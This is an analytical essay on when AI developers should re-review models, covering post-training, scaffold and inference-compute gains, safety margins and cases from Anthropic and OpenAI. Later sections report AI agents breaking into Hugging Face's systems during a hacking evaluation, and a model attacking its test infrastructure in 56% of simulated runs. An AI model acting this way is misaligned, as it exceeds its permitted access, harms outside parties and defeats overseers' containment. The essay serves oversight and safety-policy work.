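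A technique with a gain of 5 exceeds a fourfold trigger by itself if the developer calculates effective compute from scores on the relevant tasks, but it has no effect on a calculation based on pretraining loss. Anthropic's old policy dealt with this by using elapsed months to account for post-training improvements, based on an informal estimate that they increased effective compute threefold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain takes almost 18 months (12 × ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 17.6), but a developer could get it in weeks by adopting one good technique, at least on the tasks the technique suits.

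### Do gains multiply?

Three fivefold gains would combine into a 125-fold gain if they multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is usually much lower when the techniques help with the same task, but they had little data, and it was mixed.

Google's Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on scientific text, could also generate many answers and submit the most common one, a method called majority voting. On a test of school mathematics, fine-tuning alone had an estimated gain of 5, and adding voting raised it only to 6. Voting raised the gain from 5 to 12 on a mixed science test and from 67 to 2,400 on university problem sets. Davidson and colleagues found some of their highest estimates implausible and attributed them to the simple curve they had used to extrapolate.

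DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, had a more modest gain. Its developers added six techniques one at a time to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques produced most of the improvement, and three slightly lowered the score. Together, the six techniques improved performance about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute would have.

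Gains from techniques that do the same job, such as two ways of choosing the best answer, should overlap heavily. Other techniques may reinforce each other. For example, a model trained through reinforcement learning to notice and fix its mistakes can make better use of a large computing budget than one that repeats them. A developer therefore has to test techniques in combination, because multiplying their published gains could overstate or understate the total.

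### Post-training on the same base model

Post-training changes the weights of an existing base model, and the compute it requires varies widely. According to Ord (2025) in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, OpenAI's early training of models to follow instructions took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining, whereas xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining.

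METR (2024) measured how much post-training improved GPT-4. It tested several versions of the model, all with the same simple scaffold, on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a server, writing a small web service or answering difficult science questions with a browser. The base model succeeded 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version 30% of the time. That improvement was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold.

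The 5% may be too low, because METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the base model. METR also chose some of the tasks because a similar agent could do at least a few of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents at that level. But OpenAI had probably put less effort into training GPT-4 for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, so a later developer or an attacker might be able to improve its performance on dangerous tasks more. Either way, a dangerous-capability test run straight after pretraining would have been a poor guide to the capabilities of the model OpenAI released.

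Results from reasoning models suggest that the gains have since grown. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical pretraining losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. The estimates by Ho and colleagues imply that a 10-point gap on that index, like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, is equivalent to roughly a sixfold increase in training compute. On the same conversion, o1's lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to an increase of about 16-fold, and o3's to about 50-fold. These figures are crude because the calculation converts between two scales, depends on data from twelve Llama models, and attributes to post-training an advantage that comes partly from longer reasoning. But even half of o1's lead would be equivalent to about a fourfold increase.

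The developer has the most freedom to do this work. A customer can usually fine-tune only through the developer's interface, which limits the methods available. METR had only this kind of access to GPT-4 and thought full access to the weights might have given substantially better results. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads published ones, can use any method but still needs chips, data and skill. AI agents may make the skill easier to obtain. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* tracks how well they can post-train small models without human help.

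A count of training compute would rise noticeably after reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's, but would barely change after a run that added only 0.3%. The count also depends on someone reporting the run, because regulators have no independent checks on training, including fine-tuning and distillation, as Ansari notes.

A capability test will detect the gain if someone runs it on the new weights, but the model's name may stay the same when the weights change. The Decoder reported that a later checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of Claude Mythos did better in simulated cyberattacks than the version Britain's AI Security Institute had tested earlier. The earlier version had completed one of the simulated attacks in only three of ten attempts. Anyone relying on that result would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners were using by then.

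### Scaffolding and tools

A new scaffold requires no training and often takes little more than a programmer's time and any extra computation it uses. A customer can write one without asking the model's developer. Only a capability test that uses the new scaffold can detect the resulting improvement.

METR's study suggested that the gains from this route are small. After measuring the effect of OpenAI's post-training, METR gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 better prompts, a browser, and tools for editing files and structuring its reasoning. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't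 easy to make a model dramatically more capable once a competent developer has fine-tuned it to act as an agent.

Results from 2026 show that the set-up can still matter a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, all of which humans can solve. Its publisher, ARC Prize, tests models in two set-ups. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models, these features keep hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

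*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes scores of 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the adapted one for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives more detail for that model's predecessor.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
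| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

At maximum effort, the GPT-6 Astra runs cost about $17,000 in the adapted set-up, compared with $26,000 in the standard one, so higher spending does not explain the improvement. On games that the model solved in both set-ups, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) when it could keep its reasoning. More reasoning effort in the standard set-up made up for some of what the model had lost between moves, but the effort setting hardly mattered when its reasoning was preserved.

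The change of set-up raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points, whereas moving from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in the standard set-up added less than 8. The same weights would have scored well below or well above a review trigger set at 80%, depending on the software around them.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard set-up, since it wants to compare models under identical conditions. But a safety reviewer wants to know what users can achieve, so the higher score is the relevant one, because OpenAI's customers can use OpenAI's features. The difference between the scores is under-elicitation if the features exist when the review takes place, since the reviewers should have used them. It is a later gain if the developer adds the features after the review.

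Outside teams can also find a better set-up. ARC Prize gave its first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, a team whose software let a small open model play by writing and running Python code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs later won the full competition with 72.56%. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the competition may have used different games.

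### More inference compute

Using more computation on each task is the easiest way to improve capabilities without a new large training run, because it requires no training or programming. It often means changing a setting and paying a larger bill. Ord cites an estimate that ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute, though the benefit often levels off after a few further tenfold increases.

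At that exchange rate, a user could match a fourfold increase in training compute by using between 4 and 18 times as much inference compute on a task. (The upper figure assumes that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth a threefold increase in training compute, so matching a fourfold increase takes 10^(ln 4 ÷ ln 3) ≈ 18 times as much.) That would be expensive for a company serving millions of customers but not for someone who cares about only a few tasks.

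This difference is central to Ord's argument about governance, first published in February 2025 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If the best performance requires a lot of inference compute, a thief who wants to run a stolen model as a business still has to pay most of the cost, so the weights are worth less. Someone who wants help with a single biological weapon doesn't need to serve customers, and for that person, extra inference compute makes more models good enough.

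Using more inference compute also weakens compute thresholds. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times the inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. This is a possibility rather than a forecast, and it requires each tenfold increase in inference compute to be worth about a 5.6-fold increase in training compute, with no levelling off over four such increases. At the bottom of the estimated range, the same increase in inference compute would make the model perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's.

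Ord was writing when pretraining seemed to be slowing down, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 have since cast doubt on that slowdown. The argument about thresholds still holds, because a model can benefit from inference compute however fast pretraining advances. Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably still use a lot of training compute. One proposed adjustment is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models post-trained to use long reasoning. It would cover more of the relevant models but make the rule more complicated.

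### What a larger token budget reveals

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the security company Irregular to measure how inference compute affects AI models' success at hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

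In METR's earlier study, by contrast, GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. AISI found that models released since November 2025 make much better use of long attempts, and that 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A customer with a few hundred dollars could afford many attempts of that length.

A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), converts the results into time horizons, here meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack on a network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

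The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had found that the horizon on its hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, so a trigger based on the rate of progress could fire at one budget and not at the other.

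Evaluators keep using small budgets partly because they make measurement easier. AISI says that without its limit, models would succeed so often on its short hacking tasks that it could not calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable across models, but those results understate what each model can do.

### The case for worrying less

Many enhancements help with only a narrow range of tasks. A verifier trained on mathematics, for example, does nothing for virology. Inference compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. AISI found that every model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, levelled off within its usual budget. Work on biological weapons may be more like medicine than hacking in this respect, because a model can't tell by reasoning alone whether a culture has grown. If so, the large gains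 in AISI's cyber results are weak evidence about biological risk.

METR's scaffolding result also shows that a good deal of effort can produce a small improvement. Forecasts of such gains do not yet help much in identifying which techniques will matter. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up to the work by Davidson and colleagues, warns that it contains a lot of guesswork.

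A better reason for reassurance is that developers build successful techniques into their next models, which then get their own reviews. Step-by-step thinking began as a prompt, and developers now train reasoning models to do it. A new model can also bring a larger gain than any change to an old one. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, less than two months before GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. That 55-point rise is larger than the 37 points GPT-6 Astra gained from the adapted set-up. If reviewers examine each new model thoroughly, they may see most of the important gains soon after those gains appear.

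An old model still exists after its successor arrives, and building one technique into the new model leaves room for others. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer uses extra inference compute to get better answers, trains a new model to give those answers without the extra compute, and then repeats the process. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, in this way. Even after many rounds of learning from its own search, the final version had a playing-strength rating of 3,055 without searching and 5,185 when it could search through possible moves.

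AISI's results for language models fit this pattern. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so the difference between a low-budget score and what users can achieve has been growing. New models therefore need thorough reviews, but these reviews leave a larger gap to cover after each release.

### When to test again

Testing after every post-training run is the most direct response to changes in the weights. The developer knows when a run has finished and can test the result before anyone else uses it. Full testing after every small update would be wasteful, so Google uses a lighter check to decide whether to repeat its full assessment. Testing after each run doesn't address changes to scaffolds or budgets, and it can't cover fine-tuning by someone who has stolen the weights. To cover fine-tuning by customers, the developer would have to test each customer's version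 or try to find out in advance how much such training could add.

Retesting deployed models on fixed dates can pick up gains from all three routes because it doesn't require anyone to know what has changed, provided the testers use the best scaffold available on that date and a budget that a determined user could afford. The work grows with the number of models still in use. Testing only the newest model would reduce the work but risks missing tasks on which older models are stronger. In AISI's data, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

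Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers could also monitor how customers use a model and restrict access when someone builds a risky enhancement. Such monitoring could prompt a test between the fixed dates, but it works only while the model runs on servers that the developer controls.

Testing at several budgets is the only response that can warn the developer before users reach a higher level of performance. Suppose Heron's developer tests the August scaffold at its normal budget and at a tenth of it, and gets scores of 43 and 31. The tenfold increase in budget added 12 points. If the next tenfold increase adds as much, the score will reach 55, past the capability threshold of 50. The developer would have this estimate in August, two months before users began spending that much.

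The forecast is less precise than the tests behind it. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the forecast has a standard error of about 6.7 points (√(4 × 3² + 3²)), so the true figure could easily be on either side of the threshold. The curve might also flatten, which would make the review a false alarm. AISI is developing methods to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs but treats their reliability as an open question.

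For hacking tasks, testers can often afford to run the expensive test instead of extrapolating from shorter runs. At $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Extrapolation is more useful for longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Testers could use shorter runs to decide which week-long tasks are worth paying to run in full.

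Testing a model at a series of budgets cannot predict how it will perform with a scaffold that nobody has written yet. In July, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that it kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material. OpenAI said the model then beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, where the official scores were 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. In the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move, so a curve fitted to those results would not have predicted its performance with the new settings.

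## Lead times, safety margins and recorded cases

A review trigger's lead time is the time between its alarm and the model becoming dangerous. The trigger is on time if this exceeds the time the developer needs to test the model, decide what the results mean and install stronger safeguards. A test that misses a fivefold gain and a test that finishes three days late both shorten the lead time, so both errors can be measured in months and compared.

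### How much time a margin gives

Suppose a trigger fires while a model is still a factor of M in effective compute below a capability threshold, and effective compute grows G-fold a year. The model then reaches the threshold after

lead = ln M ÷ ln G years

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold (G = 9). A sixfold margin gives a lead of ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years, or 9.8 months. If the pace of progress doubles, G becomes 81 and the lead halves to 4.9 months.

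Anthropic chose these rates as an illustration, but METR's central estimate is that the company's pace has doubled. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, a sixfold margin would give a lead of 7.5 to 3.3 months.

Under-elicitation reduces the safety margin from the outset. If testers miss a g-fold gain, the real margin is M ÷ g. The table starts from a sixfold margin.

| Gain the tests missed | Margin left | Lead at 9× a year | Lead at 81× a year |
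|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 2× | 3× | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 3× | 2× | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 5× | 1.2× | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |

A missed fivefold gain is realistic, since most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. With only a 1.2-fold margin left, there would be no time to install safeguards, because the model would reach the threshold just as the assessment ended, or halfway through it at the faster pace.

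Installing safeguards can take much longer than testing. In October 2024, Anthropic described in its policy change log stronger safeguards that it was already building, and it activated them seven months later, in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). This is only a rough guide to how long such work takes, because Anthropic had started before October and was not responding to an alarm.

If a developer needs seven months for safeguards and one for the assessment, a sixfold margin is enough at ninefold annual growth, with less than two months to spare. At 81-fold growth, it is about three months too short. To also allow for a fivefold gain that the tests missed, the margin would have to be 5 × 9^(8/12) ≈ 22 at ninefold growth and 5 × 81^(8/12) ≈ 94 at 81-fold growth. Margins that wide cause many false alarms. If the tests had missed nothing, a 22-fold margin at ninefold growth would start the review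 almost 17 months before the model crossed the threshold.

The interval between tests also reduces the safety margin. Google's 2024 framework set its pass mark sixfold below the critical level and called for new tests after every sixfold increase. A model that scored just below the pass mark in one round could therefore reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time for a review. The separate three-month rule for fine-tuning would usually have made the next round happen sooner.

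If a model passed the early warning tests before the safeguards were ready, Google's fallback was to pause further development or deployment, or to add protections such as more precise tests. A pause can extend a short lead time considerably because it stops the gains that come from training, but customers can still build better scaffolds for a model they already have.

### Anthropic's lapses in 2024

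When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it also reported four ways in which it had fallen short of that policy:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with tests it considered stronger, without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
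- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin.

The missed deadline is the easiest of these to notice and probably the least important. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it rises by about 2% during the three-day delay. Asking a model to reason step by step can have a much larger effect. Even a threefold gain, well below the estimate by Davidson and colleagues, would equal six months of growth, or about sixty times the delay.

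Anthropic used the three extra days to improve its elicitation. If that work recovered a gain of more than 2%, the late result was more useful than an on-time result would have been.

The missing margin is a harder problem. To set a pass mark with a sixfold margin, testers need to know what score to expect from a model with a sixth of the effective compute of one at the threshold. Anthropic said its techniques could not make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

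The new policy dropped the number and instead required staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available post-training methods. It was honest to stop promising a margin that nobody could measure, but without a figure for M, nobody can calculate the lead.

Anthropic tested late by its own schedule. A member of its staff said its models were still far below the thresholds, and if that is right, Anthropic probably did not miss a dangerous model. Outsiders have to trust that judgement. Anthropic recorded the limitations of its tests in an internal report, so outsiders cannot calculate how far better elicitation would have raised the scores or how much of the margin would have remained.

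### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's next policy treated an inconclusive result as crossing the threshold. The company applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold in that case was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability but could no longer rule it out.

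The company therefore released the model with the safeguards it had been building since the previous year. These safeguards included classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks, and tighter security for the model's weights.

The trigger came in time to guard against misuse by customers, because the safeguards were active when customers first got Opus 4. It may have come early, since Anthropic never showed that the model had crossed the threshold.

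The timing is unclear for theft of the weights, which can happen before a release. Outsiders do not know when in training Anthropic's doubts would first have been justified, or how well it was protecting the weights at that point. Earlier in May, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Outsiders cannot tell whether it could have met the older standard by the release date.

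A trigger can also fire on time and lead to safeguards that don't fully work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers and revised its earlier rating of that risk for the worse. A developer that counts safeguards as installed once they are switched on could overlook such a gap, so installation time should include checking that they work.

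### Astra

Astra was still in development on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI then imposed security requirements on internal work with the model, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, not only training and evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some training and evaluation met the new requirements but a significant number of workloads were still paused. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold and restarted on 28 August.

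The Astra finding did not cause all of this delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. It held back the larger runs for longer while it set higher security standards for them. The delay is therefore a poor measure of how long a developer needs to respond to a capability trigger alone.

On 1 September, 25 days after announcing its doubts, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws.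 In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

This second round of evidence took 25 days to gather. If OpenAI had waited for it before acting, it would have spent that time developing a Critical model under the old controls.

The trigger was early enough for the public release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The company also decided to restrict access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

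The trigger probably came late for work inside OpenAI. A Critical model also needs stronger safeguards during development, and on 7 August OpenAI had to stop work that was already under way without them. Staff had been running a Critical model under weaker controls, unless Astra gained the decisive skills in the last few days before the tests or afterwards. An outsider cannot work out how long this lasted without the dates and scores of earlier checkpoints.

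The Hugging Face incident may have involved a missed trigger. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High, the level below Critical. Fortune (2026) reports that another model, unreleased and unnamed, also played a key role, that OpenAI has since deactivated it, and that the company did not learn of the hack until a week after it happened. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the unnamed model would have met the Critical threshold. If it would have, the trigger never fired for it. If not, models below the threshold could already break into another company's systems, and a timely Critical trigger would not have prevented the hack.

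### Anthropic's models of July 2026

In mid-August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models as of 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

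If they had crossed it, the warning was late, though nobody has shown that any harm followed. METR did not settle the matter even with access to private information, and readers have even less information because of Anthropic's redactions.

The public learned of METR's doubt 113 days after the date the report described. In that time, effective compute would have roughly doubled at ninefold annual growth, or almost quadrupled at the doubled pace. Anthropic used to require a completely new assessment after a fourfold increase.

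Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. In its original review in May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

A third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that a model with harmful goals of its own might sabotage Anthropic's work. In October, the reviewers agreed that this risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

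For a review trigger, that last doubt matters more than the low estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the company's methods produce a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 7.6%. If the methods produced a "low" result just 5% of the time when the risk was high, the same result would reduce that chance to about 0.6%.

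Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so some of their doubts may reflect omissions from the report rather than limits on what the company can detect. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing also depends on being able to measure capabilities. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. As tests saturate, the claim that "the models are not capable enough" becomes harder to defend.

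### Treating doubt as a crossing

In the cases of Opus 4 and Astra, the developer strengthened safeguards without waiting for proof. Under a rule that requires this, reviews happen earlier when there is uncertainty, instead of being postponed.

Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has a capability threshold of 50 out of 100 tasks. It passes 34 in May (95% interval about 25 to 44) and 43 in August (about 34 to 53). In August, the developer can no longer rule out a true success rate of 50%, so it starts to install safeguards two months before Heron crosses the threshold.

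The rule works less well when the test is biased. A developer that repeated May's set-up in August would get the same interval and see no reason to doubt it. Adding tasks would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

Anthropic expected the rule to cause some false alarms. It wrote that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. Users bear part of the burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

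Another difficulty is that the developer decides how much doubt is enough to trigger a review. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Besides those assessments, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible compromise, because the report contained much of the analysis that a crossing would have required. But Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as having crossed a threshold because it was unsure whether the model had, and it did not do the same for Opus 4.6. Outsiders could not check how much doubt was enough for a model to count as having crossed.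 Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy.

A company that acts on doubt also needs safeguards that are ready to use. If they weren't ready, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed interim measures, such as blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for a dangerous subject, or storing the weights on an isolated network. If those weren't enough, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. Some of these steps could take days instead of months, so even a one-month lead might be enough. They would also disrupt customers who depended on the model.

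### Adding a calendar backstop

A backstop sets the longest time a developer may go without a review, regardless of the other triggers. If that limit is T months and effective compute grows by a factor of G per year, it can grow by a factor of G^(T/12) between reviews. A six-month limit allows threefold growth at the normal pace and ninefold growth at the doubled pace. Limiting growth to threefold at the doubled pace would require a review every three months.

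Anthropic had used that interval and abandoned it because frequent testing left too little time for better testing. Faster progress therefore increases both the need for the backstop and the staff time it takes. More staff would help, but some tests, such as trials with human novices, take a long time however many people run them.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 change, accepted six months as adequate for now. Once models came closer to being dangerous, its author wanted developers to test the final version of each model before release rather than rely on a test of an earlier version. The author acknowledged that this is expensive, delays releases and gives companies a reason to rush the tests.

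A more flexible rule would shorten the interval only for models near a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. A developer could set test dates in the same way, for example by retesting after half the estimated lead, or about five months for a lead of 9.8 months. This would save work on weak models, but it depends on estimating the margin, which Anthropic could not do with confidence in 2024.

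### Letting the earliest trigger decide

A developer can set a compute limit, a capability score limit and a review date, and start a review as soon as any of the three is reached. Suppose each trigger has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous change and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a given period. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss falls to 2.7% (0.3³), while the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³).

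In practice, triggers share some of their errors. Effective compute calculated from test scores will miss the same hidden skills as the tests, so using both adds little protection. A combination works better when its parts fail for different reasons. A review scheduled by date happens even if the tests are poor, and a count of training compute does not depend on whether a model is hiding its abilities. Staff and customer reports of surprising model behaviour would add another independent source, but they would need someone to read them.

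The three October 2024 policies were already partly of this kind, since each had at least one condition besides effective compute. Their conditions covered different sorts of progress, but most of them led to the same set of capability tests. Adding triggers gives testers more chances to examine a model but doesn't improve what the tests can detect.

Combined triggers can also interfere with each other. Suppose Heron's six-month test is due in August, but a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a review in March, when the model scores only 22. If the developer restarts the six-month count after that review, the next test moves from August to September, and the early review has cut the two-month lead to one month. Keeping the original date would avoid this but require one more round of testing.

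If a quarter of all periods bring a false alarm, staff may start to treat reviews as a formality. A short first check, like those Google and OpenAI now use, can limit the effort spent on false alarms.

### Reviewing models before internal use

A review before release would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face hack, and Astra's trigger probably came late for internal work. Reviewing a model before staff can use it widely would close part of this gap. Anthropic's August report has a section on its review process before internal deployment. The company has a looser deadline of 30 days for telling the public about a riskier internal model. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it rises about 1.2-fold in 30 days, which would use up the whole margin left after a missed fivefold gain.

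Testers have to run a model to review it, which can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym when they broke into outside systems. A developer therefore needs to contain a model before it knows whether containment is necessary.

OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after an incident, and a model may find a route of attack that the next test does not cover.

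The main drawback is delay, because a long training run produces many checkpoints and a full review of each would bring research to a halt. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Staged access would cause less delay. Staff could run a few automated tests in an isolated environment, then let a small group use the model under close monitoring, and complete the full review before anyone uses it for large autonomous projects. But a weak early test could let a dangerous model through to the next stage.

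Monitoring can catch some of what those tests miss. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single task, so a false alarm interrupts one job instead of delaying a release.
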